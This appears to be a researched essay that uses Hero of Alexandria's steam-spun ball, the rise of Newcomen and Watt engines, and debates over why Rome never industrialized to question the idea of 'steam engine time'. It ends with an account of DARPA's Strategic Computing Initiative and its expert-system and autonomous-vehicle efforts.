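# Hero of Alexandria's Aeolipile and Why Transformative Inventions Can Stall

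## What did Hero build, and why was it not an engine?

The aeolipile is a hollow metal ball that spins when steam escapes from two bent nozzles on its sides. Hero of Alexandria, a Greek writer on mechanics in Roman Egypt, described it in the first century AD, in the earliest surviving account of steam turning anything. No steam device came into wide industrial use until about 1700. Historians have argued about that gap since the nineteenth century, and writers on technology, recently including some who write about artificial intelligence, cite it as proof that an invention can exist long before it matters. How well the gap supports that claim depends on what the ball could do and how far it was from an engine that anyone would pay to run.

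Apart from his books, Hero left almost no trace. He quotes Archimedes, who died around 212 BC, and Pappus quotes him around AD 320, so he could have lived at any time in the five centuries between them. The best clue is a lunar eclipse visible at both Alexandria and Rome, which Hero refers to in the *Dioptra*, a work on surveying. Pearse, in *The date of Hero of Alexandria*, reports that only the eclipse of AD 62 fits. The classicist Paul Keyser, in *A New Look at Heron's "Steam Engine"*, puts Hero's active years at about AD 55–68.

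The ball comes from the *Pneumatica*, Hero's book on devices that run on air, water and heat. In the English version, *The pneumatics of Hero of Alexandria*, Hero opens with an argument about air, empty space and compression before describing the devices. A survey of Greek mechanical texts on the history site Brewminate lists them: jars and drinking horns for parties, ornamental displays, medical instruments, pumps, and musical organs, one of which gets its air from a windmill.

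### The ball on the cauldron

Hero describes the device in a few sentences, as item 11 of his second book. A lidded cauldron of water stands over a fire. A bent tube runs up through the lid and into the side of a hollow ball. A pivot fixed to the lid supports the opposite side, so the ball can turn. Two small tubes, bent at right angles in opposite directions, stick out of the ball at opposite ends of a diameter. When the water boils, steam rises through the feed tube into the ball, escapes through the small tubes and turns the ball "as in the case of the dancing figures", an earlier item in the book. Hero does not name the device or state a purpose for it. The heading *The Steam-Engine* comes from the English edition that Bennet Woodcroft edited in 1851.

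"Aeolipile" on its own now normally means Hero's spinning ball, though the classicist Landels calls that a mistake. Modern writers took the name from a different device. Vitruvius, a Roman architect of the first century BC, used it for a hollow bronze vessel with one small hole and no turning parts, which blows out a strong blast when the water inside it boils. By the early seventeenth century, according to Kitsikopoulos in *Innovation and Technological Diffusion*, people commonly used this blower to melt glass and metal and to get household fires going. Claims that "the aeolipile" had practical uses are usually about the blower.

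People also confuse Hero's ball with a separate device that opens temple doors. In that device, a fire on an altar heats trapped air, the air pushes water into a hanging bucket, and the bucket's weight pulls the doors open. Keyser found the confusion in an engineering textbook of 1908, and it still circulates.

### How much power could it give?

Steam leaving a nozzle pushes back on the nozzle, as water does on the arms of a lawn sprinkler. For a spinning ball with nozzles at its rim, the power before friction is

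P = ṁu(v − u)

where ṁ is the mass of steam that leaves each second, v is the speed of the jet measured from the nozzle, and u is the speed of the nozzle round its circle. The subtraction is there because the ball has to bring the steam up to speed u on its way from the axis to the rim, and that uses up part of the push. A ball at rest gives no power, since a push that moves nothing does no work. A ball whose nozzles travel as fast as the jet gives none either, because the whole push then goes into carrying steam round. For a given jet speed, power peaks halfway between, with the nozzles at half the speed of the jet.

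Suppose a ball like Hero's has a radius of 10 cm and turns at 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm), so that its nozzles move at 15.7 metres per second. One kilowatt of heat boils about 0.39 grams of water a second, starting from cold. If the steam leaves at 129 metres per second, which takes a boiler pressure about a twentieth of an atmosphere above the air outside, the output is about 0.7 watts, or 0.07 percent of the heat. A labourer can sustain about 75 watts, so matching one would take about 110 kilowatts of heat.

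Running the ball faster helps, but not enough. If the jet speed stays the same, the formula gives a maximum of about 1.6 watts per kilowatt, at about 6,200 rpm.

A speed of 1,500 rpm is realistic. Landels built a working replica that reached it, and suggested in *Engineering in the Ancient World* (1978) that Hero's ball may have been the fastest-spinning object of its time, except perhaps for spinning tops. His worst problem was the joint where the feed tube enters the ball, which leaked steam if it was loose and lost power to friction if it was tight. He guessed that overall efficiency might have been as low as 1 percent, and calculated that a large version doing one man's work would then burn 26.8 million joules of fuel an hour. He concluded that the labour of fetching the fuel and tending the fire would cost far more than the man.

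That guess now looks too high. In *Hero's steam engine*, A. Evan Lewis describes building several versions and putting one to work through a worm gear that reduced its speed by a factor of 44. The best of them spun at 5,400 rpm with no load, and lifted 300 grams half a metre in about 15 seconds. That is 0.1 watts of output, while the boiler absorbed about 781 watts of heat as it warmed, giving an efficiency of 0.0128 percent. Some of the loss occurred in the gear rather than the ball. Lewis had predicted 1.5 percent in *Calculation of the power required to lift a weight*, but he counted only the heat needed to bring the water to the boil. Turning the boiling water into steam takes over five times as much additional heat, and including it lowers the prediction to about a quarter of one percent. Lewis could find a speed for only one other maker's model, John Bentley's, which reached 1,500 rpm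 with steam at about an eighth of an atmosphere above the outside air pressure.

| Basis | Efficiency | Heat needed to match one labourer (75 W) | Charcoal per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landels's guess | 1% | 7.5 kW | about 1 kg |
| Illustrative calculation | 0.07% | 110 kW | about 14 kg |
| Lewis's measured model | 0.0128% | 590 kW | about 76 kg |

The charcoal column uses Landels's heating value of 27.8 million joules per kilogram. The figures in its lower two rows exclude the heat that escapes around the cauldron, so a real fire would need more charcoal.

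Higher pressure would give a faster jet and a better result, but the ball would also have to spin faster. At a jet speed of 377 metres per second, the figure Lewis uses for the speed of sound in steam, the formula allows about 1.4 percent, and only if a ball of 10 cm radius turns at 18,000 rpm. James Watt recognised the same problem in 1784, when he heard of a rival engine that worked by steam jets. *Steam Revolution* (2024) recounts that he calculated the jets would need a speed of 1,300 feet (about 400 metres) per second because steam is so thin. He stopped worrying, and wrote that the rival could do little harm "without god makes it possible for things to move 1000 feet" a second. Turning a shaft with moving steam was a sound idea, but practical steam turbines arrived only in the 1880s, with good steel and precise machine tools, more than a century and a half after the piston engine. Gustaf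 de Laval's rotor spun at tens of thousands of rpm. Charles Parsons let the steam lose its pressure gradually across a row of rotors so that none had to spin as fast, and his prototype still ran at 18,000 rpm.

### Toy, missed engine or experiment?

The ball was a poor source of power, and accounts differ on what it was for. Linda Hall Library's *Hero of Alexandria* gives one common answer, that Hero's machines were toys meant to amuse. The other common answer is that the ball was an undeveloped engine, and British Library's *Ancient steam engines* calls it surprising that ancient scientists seem not to have recognised its potential. People who take this second view usually look for what was missing. A. G. Drachmann, a historian of ancient technology, thought steam engines had to wait for iron pipes with screw joints. Landels takes a position between the two. He calls the ball a toy, but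 points out that elsewhere in his work Hero describes valves, a spherical pressure vessel, and cylinders with pistons, and that nobody put them together.

Keyser rejects both answers. He thinks Hero was too good a mechanic to have designed such a bad engine by accident. The feed joint must either leak or rub. The ball spins too fast for simple gearing and is too light to act as a flywheel, which would keep the machine running smoothly when the load changes. A sphere is also harder to make than a cylinder, and it is awkward to attach a gear to one. Hero had described a windmill and knew about water wheels, so he could have used a better layout, with a jet of steam aimed at a wheel with vanes.

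Some of these points are weaker than others. Hero knew the worm gear, and Lewis's crane shows that one can slow the ball to a useful speed, though this loses power. A sphere also withstands internal pressure better than other shapes, as Keyser himself says of another of Hero's vessels. But Hero's description includes no shaft, pulley or gear to take power from the ball, and this omission is hard to explain if he meant the device to do work.

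Keyser himself proposes that the ball was an experiment against Aristotle. In *On the Movement of Animals*, Aristotle argues that anything that moves itself must push against something outside it that stays still and resists. He says a man sitting in a boat cannot move it by pushing on it or by blowing, however hard he blows. By the same reasoning, he argues that no agent inside the heavens could turn them. Hero's ball turns, driven only by the steam that leaves it. It also contradicts Aristotle's claim that air naturally moves upward and only the heavenly element naturally moves in circles. On this reading, even the leaky joint is useful because it lets the audience see that the axle is not pushing the ball.

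Some evidence supports the view that the ball was a demonstration. Keyser traces it back to simpler vessels, several of which were demonstrations. Straton, a later head of Aristotle's school, used a metal sphere with a tube in it to show that air can be compressed. Hero remarks in the *Pneumatica* that one of his devices makes water rise "contrary to nature", so he sometimes had theory in mind.

Keyser's account of the ball's purpose is a clever guess, but Hero's own explanation of why such devices turn makes it unlikely. Hero says the ball works like his dancing figures, which stand on a small stage that hot air spins inside a transparent altar. In the passage Lewis quotes, the air comes out of the bent tubes and, "meeting with resistance from the sides of the altar", makes the figures revolve. Hero therefore seems to have thought that the jet pushed against something outside, as Aristotle's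 theory required, and someone who believed that would hardly have built the ball to prove Aristotle wrong. Keyser also cites no ancient writer who used it against Aristotle. He still makes a strong case that Hero never meant the ball as an engine. Its most likely purpose may simply have been to amaze people. In his introduction, in Landels's translation, Hero says that some of his devices have everyday uses and that others produce "quite remarkable effects", and a ball that spins by itself over a pot of boiling water surely belongs in the second group.

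### The engines that worked

The first useful steam engines avoided the problem of speed because they didn't use a jet. They used steam mainly to empty a container. Steam takes up roughly 1,600 times the space of the water it came from, so when it condenses in a closed vessel, it leaves the vessel almost empty. The air outside, which presses with a weight of about ten tonnes on each square metre, then pushes water or a piston into the empty space. This produces a large, slow push at a steam pressure low enough for a weak boiler.

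Thomas Savery patented a pump of this kind in 1698. As Howes describes in *The origins of the steam engine*, steam from a boiler fills a vessel, and cold water poured over the outside condenses it, which draws water up a pipe from below. Fresh steam then forces that water further up. The pump had two vessels, so one could draw water while the other pushed it out. Savery advertised the pump to mine managers in 1702 as *The Miner's Friend*, but APS's *July 2, 1698* (2018) notes that mines did not take to it at first, though it did well enough supplying country houses. The drawing stroke could lift water only about 34 feet, the limit that air pressure can support. Lifting it higher required steam at pressures that strained the boilers and pipes.

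Thomas Newcomen's engine, running by 1712, had a piston that hung from one end of a rocking beam, with the pump rods on the other. The weight of the rods pulled the piston up while steam at little more than ordinary air pressure filled the cylinder beneath it. A spray of cold water inside the cylinder condensed the steam, the outside air pushed the piston down, and the beam lifted the rods and the mine water. Then steam came in again. Engineers call this an atmospheric engine because air pressure drove the pump. The rods could reach far below the beam, so the depth from which the engine could raise water no longer depended on suction.

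According to a University of Houston history, the first Newcomen engine had a cylinder almost two feet across and eight feet high, and lifted about 130 gallons of water a minute from 150 feet down, at some five and a half horsepower. That is about 4 kilowatts, or the work of more than fifty labourers, and some forty thousand times the power Lewis got from his ball. Yet the Wikipedia article *History of the steam engine* puts the efficiency of both Savery's and Newcomen's engines below 1 percent, no better than Landels's guess for Hero's device. Buyers evidently accepted low efficiency, at least at coal mines, if the machine was powerful enough to replace a gang of men or a team of horses.

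Much of the waste came from heating and cooling the same cylinder at every stroke. According to *Watt steam engine* (2018), another Wikipedia article, James Watt noticed how inefficient the engine was in 1763 while repairing a model of it for the University of Glasgow. Two years later he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot. His patent of October 1781, which Andrew Carnegie quotes in the chapter *Second Patent* of his biography of Watt, covered ways of "producing a continued rotative motion around an axis" to drive mills and other machines. Steam could readily turn the wheels of a factory only with engines of that type, and this is the job people tend to imagine for Hero's ball.

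### Did it take the science of the vacuum?

On the standard account, nobody could have designed these engines before the 1640s, because nobody knew that air has weight. Most scholars thought a vacuum was impossible and that water followed a pump's piston because nature would not allow an empty space. In 1644 Evangelista Torricelli and Vincenzo Viviani filled glass tubes with mercury and opened them at the bottom. The mercury always fell to the same height, however much room there was above it, and Torricelli reasoned that the air outside was holding the column up. Otto von Guericke then pumped the air out of a pair of metal hemispheres and showed how much force it took to pull them apart. Michigan Tech's *Rise of Heat Engines* (2018) connects this demonstration with the idea that the atmosphere could do work. *The Great Invention and its Predecessors*, a chapter from another life of Watt,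 describes the discovery of a force "provided by nature free of charge". Denis Papin tried condensing steam under a piston, and Newcomen made it work. Kitsikopoulos makes the strong claim that there would have been no modern steam engine without the discovery of the vacuum.

The historian Anton Howes (2022), in *Why wasn't the Steam Engine Invented Earlier?*, doubts that the science was necessary. His evidence starts with ancient devices other than the spinning ball. In the third century BC, Philo of Byzantium described a closed vessel of air with a tube leading into water. Warming the vessel pushed water out, and cooling it drew the water back. Hero turned this into a fountain that dripped when the sun shone on it and refilled itself afterwards. In 1615, nearly thirty years before Torricelli's experiment, the French engineer Salomon de Caus described a stronger version that used lenses to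 focus the sun on copper vessels. By then, Howes argues, people had long been using air pressure to move water without knowing that air pressure existed.

De Caus's fountain is still some way from Savery's pump. Howes explains that the fountain worked by the expansion and contraction of trapped air. Dry air expands by only about a seventh when it warms from 20 to 60 °C. Scientific American's *Romance of the Steam Engine* instead explains Hero's version by condensing vapour. Some vapour must have helped, but neither device emptied a vessel as condensing a full charge of steam does. The nearest match in Howes's history is a machine published by the French Jesuit Jean François in 1653. Steam drove the air out of a raised vessel, someone closed the vent, and as the steam cooled the vessel filled with water from below. This is half of Savery's cycle, and François suggested it for kitchens, but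 it came nine years after Torricelli. The gunmaker Kaspar Kalthoff attempted something similar near London in the late 1630s, which would settle the matter for Savery's kind of pump if we knew exactly how his machine worked.

The standard account is harder to dispute for Newcomen's engine. Someone who believes that nature abhors a vacuum can still build a suction pump and find out by trial that it fails above 34 feet. But someone who has heard that air presses on everything, and how hard, can more easily think of putting a piston in a cylinder and letting the air push it down. None of the devices from Philo to François has such a piston. However, Newcomen left so few records that nobody knows what he had read, and Forrester, in *The Invention of the Steam Engine*, quotes the historian H. W. Dickinson's view that Newcomen's engine was "little more than a combination of known parts". Papin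 knew the science as well as anyone alive and had steam condensing in a cylinder some years before Newcomen, but he was not a practical mechanic and could not overcome the mechanical difficulties.

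## Why did the Roman economy not industrialize?

Newcomen had customers waiting because coal mines were flooding and their owners would pay for anything that drained them more cheaply than horses did. Whether a Roman Newcomen could have found such customers depends on what the Roman economy was like. Historians once thought it was close to a modern one, and in the 1920s Michael Rostovtzeff saw Roman businessmen as early capitalists. Moses Finley overturned that view. In *The Ancient Economy*, first published in 1973, Finley (1999) argues that people have not always pursued growth and efficiency. He thought that rank, law and slavery shaped Roman economic life more than profit did.

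Finley's view has since lost support too. In his blog series *Collections*, the ancient historian Bret Devereaux (2022) explains that archaeologists have found large-scale trade in everyday goods, which Finley had ruled out, and that evidence of careful Roman accounting has also turned up. But the historians who revised Finley did not return to Rostovtzeff's view. They describe a rich and commercial farming society that still ran almost entirely on human and animal muscle. Few of them now ask what stopped Rome from industrializing, because they doubt that it came close.

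### Did slavery make machines pointless?

The oldest explanation is that slaves were so cheap that nobody needed machines. Flohr (2016), in *Innovation and Society in the Roman World*, finds it in lectures that the German classicist Hermann Diels published in 1914. Finley discussed it in a 1965 article, *Technical Innovation and Economic Progress in the Ancient World*, and also considered how slavery affects the masters. A blog post, *Innovation and Economic Progress in the Ancient World* (2015), reproduces the passage, in which a Louisville merchant tells Alexis de Tocqueville that slavery deprives the slave states of "the energy and spirit of enterprise". Finley warned that Greek and Roman slavery operated in a different setting from American slavery.

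The number of slaves in the empire is unknown, but most modern estimates are around a tenth of the population, with a much larger share in Italy, so free people, mainly peasants, did most of the work. Slavery did not prevent owners from wanting machines. An owner had to buy or raise slaves and then feed them, so a machine that let one slave do the work of two saved him the cost of the second. Keyser makes this point with Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which let slaves in the American South clean far more cotton, and with the mines of Roman Spain, where slaves lifted water by treading large wheels. Nineteenth-century sugar planters in Cuba and Louisiana even bought steam engines for mills that slaves worked.

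A story about the emperor Vespasian, which Wilson (2002) quotes from the biographer Suetonius in *Machines, Power and the Ancient Economy*, often appears in this debate. An engineer offered to haul some heavy columns up to the Capitol at little expense. Vespasian rewarded him handsomely for the idea but turned it down, saying that he must be allowed to feed the common people. This is a good example of a ruler refusing a labour-saving device, but the labour he was protecting was paid. At most, it suggests that fear of unemployment among free citizens held back Roman technology, and it concerns a single building project.

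A subtler version of the argument holds that because slaves did so much manual work, free people came to despise it, and a slave who improved a process could expect his master to keep the gains. This may well be true, but it is hard to test. Keyser objects that the evidence for upper-class contempt comes from the scraps of literature that happen to survive. He adds that Dionysius I, the ruler of Syracuse, overcame any such distaste in 399 BC, when he sponsored the invention of the catapult.

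### Wages and the price of fuel

The economic historian Robert Allen offers an explanation based on prices, which would apply with or without slavery. An engine replaces labour with equipment and fuel, so it saves money where wages are high and fuel is cheap. Eighteenth-century Britain had high wages and, beside its coal mines, some of the cheapest fuel in the world, so even a very wasteful engine could save money there. In a country with low wages and expensive fuel, the same engine would have lost money, and without users nobody would have had much reason to improve it.

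In *How prosperous were the Romans?* (2007), Allen estimated what Roman wages could buy, using the emperor Diocletian's edict of AD 301, which set maximum prices and wages across the empire. He calculated a family's yearly cost of living at two standards, both supplying 1,920 calories per person a day. The "respectable" standard included 26 kilograms of meat and 68 litres of wine per person a year, while bare subsistence relied mostly on grain. An unskilled Roman labourer in full work earned 56% of the cost of the respectable standard and 104% of the cost of bare subsistence. Allen estimated that a London labourer in the eighteenth century earned about four times the cost of bare subsistence.

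In *Real wages in Roman Egypt*, the historian Walter Scheidel (2008) argued that Allen had overestimated the food that came with the job, and lowered Allen's figure from 0.56 to 0.51. He then made the same calculation for Egypt, where Hero lived, using papyri from the first three centuries AD. A labourer there could afford between a quarter and a half of the respectable standard, and 70 to 90 percent of bare subsistence. A family could survive only if the wife and children earned something too.

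Roman labour was cheap, as the theory requires, but the evidence on fuel is much worse. Allen's argument depends on the ratio of wages to fuel prices, which nobody can calculate for Hero's province. Egyptian records of firewood sales never give the quantity, and Scheidel could find no usable price. Diocletian's figures are legal limits from a single year, more than two centuries after Hero.

The British side is also disputed. Jane Humphries has objected that Allen used men's wages, although women and children did much of the work that the new textile machines replaced. Allen (2013) responds in *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution* with new evidence on the work of women and children. In any case, high wages alone were not enough, since labourers in Amsterdam were also well paid and the Dutch did not industrialize first. And low wages did not stop the Romans from investing in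 at least one machine that saved a great deal of labour, the water mill, which needed no fuel.

### Did Romans care about productivity?

Finley knew about the water mill but thought it had hardly mattered. In his 1965 article, he accepted that the ancients made some technical progress but denied that it ever raised output per worker by much. In his view, a growing population therefore had to move to emptier land or live off land that its armies had conquered. He blamed cheap labour and the attitudes of landowners, who he thought wanted an income that suited their rank rather than the highest return on their investments.

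Written sources misled historians about Roman use of the water mill. Because references to mills multiply in the early Middle Ages, historians used to believe that the Romans had invented the mill and then neglected it until then. Andrew Wilson, in *The uptake of mechanical technology in the ancient world*, describes how the Swedish scholar Örjan Wikander overturned this view in 1984 by showing that the kind of text people wrote had changed. Epic poems and histories rarely mention mills, while law codes, saints' lives and monastery charters often do. No surviving literary work from the second and third centuries refers to water mills, yet most of the mills that archaeologists had excavated came from that period. By about 2006 the number of excavated sites had tripled, and the peak in those two centuries had become sharper.

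The best-known site is Barbegal, near Arles in southern France, where an aqueduct fed sixteen water wheels in the second century AD, arranged in two rows of eight down a hillside. *Reconstructing the hydraulics of the world’s first industrial complex* calls it the greatest known concentration of mechanical power in the ancient world. According to Cosmos' *Early industrial complex was built for sailors, not locals*, it could grind an estimated 25 tonnes of flour a day, enough for 27,000 people. Its actual output was lower. In *The second century CE Roman watermills of Barbegal*, Sürmelihindi, Leveau and colleagues studied limescale from the woodwork and found that the mills regularly stood idle for several months. This would make sense if they mostly supplied ships, which stayed in port for the winter.

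Kevin Greene answered Finley in 2000 in *Technological innovation and economic progress in the ancient world*. As Flohr summarises it, Greene saw antiquity as a maturing iron age, when iron tools made farming more productive. Wilson went further two years later and argued that machines had raised output per head. Some of his strongest evidence comes from mining in Spain, where Roman engineers released enough water to collapse whole hillsides and wash out the gold. He also thinks the economy as a whole may have suffered when this kind of mining stopped in the third century.

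Romans now seem to have been more interested in productive machinery than Finley claimed. But the number of mills, though it shows that the technology spread, is weak evidence of how much of the empire's work they did. According to Flohr, Scheidel doubts that the Romans added much to the techniques they took over from the Greek East, or that these techniques were enough to keep incomes rising. Devereaux reports estimates, which he warns are very speculative, that the Roman peace and better markets raised production by about a quarter. He thinks this growth brought Rome no closer to industrializing, just as improving a bicycle doesn't turn it into a motorcycle.

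### Coal, cylinders and thread

Devereaux's own explanation is that steam power developed through a series of jobs, each of which made the existing engine worth its cost and gave someone a reason to improve it. Britain happened to have all of them. By the year 1000 only about 15 percent of England was still forest, and the share kept falling, so in the sixteenth century people began to heat their homes with coal. They used up the coal near the surface and dug deeper, and the deeper mines flooded. Newcomen's engine could drain them, burning coal at the mine with no transport cost. Decades of use in mines made engines efficient enough to work elsewhere, and by then textile makers needed them. Spinning had always taken most of the labour in making cloth, and the flying shuttle worsened the shortage of thread by speeding up weaving. In 1765 James Hargreaves's spinning jenny let one worker spin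 several threads at once. Such machines could use as much turning power as anyone could supply.

Free fuel mattered because the early engines used so much of it. If the first Newcomen engine turned half a percent of its heat into work, it burned about two and a half tonnes of coal a day to produce its 4 kilowatts. A wood-fired engine would have needed four or five tonnes of firewood a day, and the nearest trees would soon have been gone. Devereaux concludes that the engine made sense only at a coal mine. This is a little too strict, since the owners of tin and copper mines in Cornwall also bought Newcomen engines and ran them on coal from Wales, which they could get because a large coal trade already existed. They complained so much about the fuel bills that they became some of Watt's best customers.

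Devereaux also argues that the Romans could not have built the engine even with the plans. Europe's rulers had spent three centuries competing to make better cannon, and a cannon is a strong metal cylinder closed at one end. The Romans had no such practice and would have had to cast the parts in bronze. This is the weakest part of his argument. Newcomen's own early cylinders were brass, and he sealed the gap around the piston with leather and a layer of water because the bore was so uneven. Roman craftsmen cast large bronze statues and made piston pumps with bronze cylinders. A cylinder two feet across would have been difficult and very expensive for them to make, but probably not impossible.

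Rome had some of the conditions that Britain had, although Devereaux says it had none. It ruled most of Britain, including the coalfields, for more than three centuries, and the Romans there burned some coal. Roman pottery kilns could fire up to 40,000 pots at a time and needed a great deal of fuel. The wheels in the Spanish mines show that mine owners would pay to remove water. Water wheels drove millstones, saws and perhaps hammers for crushing ore, so people outside the cloth trade also wanted turning power. But these conditions never occurred in the same place. The mines that needed draining produced metal, and wood was still plentiful enough that nobody had to dig deep for coal.

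The lack of spinning technology was a larger gap. The first British cotton factories ran on water power, and steam took over only gradually, as good river sites ran out. Romans who could build the Barbegal watermills could also have powered spinning machines, but they had none. They spun by hand with a weighted stick, without even a spinning wheel, and Devereaux doubts that their slow looms could have used much more thread.

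Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, replied to Devereaux in The Roots of Progress' *Why no Roman Industrial Revolution?*. He doesn't believe industry depended on such a narrow set of accidents. He finds it implausible that the world would still be pre-industrial 300 or 1,000 years later if Britain had had little coal, because eighteenth-century inventors were making progress on so many unrelated problems at once. He takes this as a sign that people had become better at solving problems in general and would have found another route to industry.

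Crawford nevertheless agrees that Rome was far from any route to industrialization. It had no cast iron, printing press or mechanical clock, no convenient way to write numbers, and no experimental method. He also lists the windmill. Hero used one to blow an organ, but there is no sign that any Roman ground grain with one, which supports Crawford's broader point that the Romans had done little with simple machines. Keyser had pointed out long before that such lists don't explain why Rome lacked these inventions. Missing equipment can't always be the reason, since a Greek could have made everything needed for Galileo's pendulum experiments.

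### Why invention kept going

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, tries to explain why the burst of invention in eighteenth-century Europe continued when those in many other societies died away. His answer begins with the difference between knowing how to do something and knowing why it works. A craftsman can discover a good method by trial and error, but if he has no idea why it works, he can't tell which changes are worth trying, and improvement soon stops.

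In Mokyr's account, this changed in Europe during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Scholars took an interest in what craftsmen did, and craftsmen learned to measure and experiment. Letters, journals, printed manuals and scientific societies let both groups learn what others had discovered. Scholars' explanations suggested new techniques, which in turn gave them more to explain. Britain also had many mechanics who could build what inventors designed, and a government that usually sided with inventors against people whose livelihoods their inventions threatened.

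The account fits the later history of the steam engine better than its beginning, because nobody knows whether Newcomen knew any science. John Smeaton roughly doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's engine before Watt's reached the market. He did this by changing one thing at a time on a test engine and recording the results.

The Romans collected and shared knowledge. After the destruction of Carthage, the Senate ordered a Latin translation of a Carthaginian book on farming. Rome got its first major public library in 39 BC, and Flohr thinks that by AD 14 it had overtaken Alexandria as a centre of knowledge. Practical skills also travelled faster and further in the empire than ever before. Yet Flohr accepts that most of what the libraries held had little or no practical use, and an essay from the Stanford Humanities Center notes that ancient craftsmen left few written records of their innovations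 for later ones to build on. Copying by hand kept books scarce. Printing might have changed this, and the Romans had screw presses for wine and olives and knew how to cast metal. However, they had no paper, and papyrus and parchment were expensive.

Keyser warns that it is "deceptively easy to suppose that some factor must have blocked progress." Knowledge grows somewhat like money at compound interest, very slowly for a long time and then fast, so a society early in the process can look stuck. This warning is useful, but knowledge can only build on earlier gains if they survive. The Roman mining techniques Wilson describes went out of use, and Devereaux thinks that most of Rome's economic gains disappeared along with the political order that had made them possible.

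### Only one industrial revolution

Of these explanations, the evidence weakens slavery the most. The others are hard to separate because eighteenth-century Britain had high wages, cheap coal, good cannon, a huge cloth trade and a lively scientific culture all at once, and Rome had none of them to the same degree. Any of these could have been essential or coincidental.

Historians can compare the origins of farming because people took it up independently in several parts of the world. The peoples of Mexico, for example, built cities on maize, which shows that farming societies don't need the wheat and ox-drawn ploughs of the Near East. Historians can't make the same comparison for industry because, as Devereaux points out, it began once and then spread everywhere before anyone else could develop it independently. He acknowledges that he can't rule out a path to industry without coal and textiles.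 Crawford argues from the long, fairly smooth rise of world output that the process was too deep to depend on British geology, but that rise also comes from a single history, in which Britain had coal.

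## What is "steam engine time", and does the Strategic Computing Initiative show it?

Devereaux and Crawford disagree about what Rome lacked, but they agree that it was not ready for steam power. Writers on technology say that an invention has to wait for "steam engine time". The phrase comes from Charles Fort, an American writer who, according to Time's *Science*, spent 26 years collecting phenomena that scientists could not explain. It appears in his book *Lo!* (1931), in a chapter about water and stones that fall out of clear skies. Fort compares human thought to a growing plant. He writes that a tree can't find out how to blossom before blossom-time, and that a society "cannot find out the use of steam engines, until comes steam-engine-time." He offers no evidence for this, and later in the chapter he says that we have "expressions", not proofs.

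People now use "steam engine time" to make two claims. The first is that no amount of talent or effort will produce a working invention while a necessary condition is missing. The second is that once all the conditions exist, somebody will probably produce it soon, and it hardly matters who.

The usual evidence for the second claim is simultaneous invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. In the 1960s, Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in Britain independently thought of packet switching, which cuts a message into small pieces that travel separately, as they still do on the internet. But these cases don't show what happens to people who try too early. To test the first claim, we need a serious attempt that failed. The Strategic Computing Initiative (SCI) is a much better example than Hero's ball, which he probably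 never meant as an engine.

### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the US military, ran the Strategic Computing Initiative (SCI) from 1983 to 1993. DARPA commissioned a history of the program and then withdrew its support, but the historians published it anyway. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives the program's total cost as $1,000,417,775.68.

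Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, believed that chips, parallel computers and AI software were all ready for large advances. Competition from Japan helped him get the money to pursue them. In 1982, the Japanese government announced its Fifth Generation project, which aimed specifically at AI (Salisbury, 2020, *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*). The Reagan administration was already increasing military spending, and according to Roland and Shiman, many in Congress found the Japanese threat more alarming than the Soviet one.

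Kahn drew his plan as a pyramid, with better ways of making chips at the bottom. These would lead to computers that split a task among many processors, which would be fast enough to run AI software that could see, understand speech and reason. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted products with deadlines because he thought Congress would pay for nothing else. The plan therefore promised a driverless vehicle for the army, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-planning system for the navy. Kahn would have preferred to develop the technology first and then see what it was good for. Under the compromise, work on the products began at the same time as the research they depended on, except that work on the vehicle began somewhat earlier.

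### Why faster computers did not rescue expert systems

The most important software in the plan was the expert system, which combines a store of if-then rules taken from human specialists with a program that applies them. A few already worked well. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation estimated that one called XCON, which chose the components for customers' orders, saved it $40 million a year. But programmers had to build each system separately for a single subject. SCI's planners wanted a general one that would work in any field once someone had loaded the rules for that field.

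They also wanted it to be far bigger and faster. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. The target was a group of cooperating systems with 30,000 rules, applying 12,000 a second. DARPA hired two young Californian companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build the general system, but neither succeeded.

Getting the rules was harder than reaching the target speed, because someone had to interview experts and write down how they reasoned, and a faster processor would not shorten the interviews. MYCIN, a program for medical diagnosis, had taken twenty person-years of work and had 475 rules. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take over 1,200 person-years.

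In large problems, the number of possibilities also grows faster than computing speed. If a problem offers ten choices at every step, a machine a hundred times faster can look only two steps further ahead. Rules work on symbols such as "road" and "tree", while a camera supplies only numbers for brightness and colour, so the system has to find the tree in the picture before it can apply any rule about trees. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work at Teknowledge, concluded in 1993 that such systems had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence."

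### A vehicle confused by pebbles

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the Autonomous Land Vehicle near Denver. It was an eight-wheeled box about the size of a small truck, with a video camera in front. At its first demonstration, in May 1985, it covered 1,016 metres of nearly straight road in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. It steered by camera for 870 of those metres and used stored information for the rest.

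After that the engineers discovered how much roads vary. The vehicle could tell pavement from dirt until heavy trucks tracked dirt onto the pavement. Shadows and asphalt patches also caused errors. In autumn, when the sun was low, polished pebbles in the road surface glittered so brightly that the vehicle could not follow the road. A new mount that turned the camera on bends made the vehicle swing from side to side until it drove off the road. The engineers corrected the software, but then the heavy camera stripped the gears of the mount whenever the vehicle stopped suddenly.

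No single program could follow every road. One worked only on flat ground, another could handle hills but not curves, and a third could handle both but was too slow on the vehicle's computers. DARPA had estimated that the vehicle's vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second. The computers of 1983 managed 30 to 40 million, so by that estimate they were 250 to 3,000 times too slow. By November 1987 the vehicle could average 14 kilometres an hour and steer around plastic trash cans. The army had shown little interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled it in April 1988.

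### What SCI did achieve

Other parts of SCI did well. Its speech researchers reached their goal of recognising 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker. DARPA also paid for several kinds of parallel computer. The best known was the Connection Machine, made by Thinking Machines. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1994 and its design died out, but it had shown that people could build, program and sell computers with thousands of processors. Many of today's parallel designs seem to go back to projects DARPA funded in those years.

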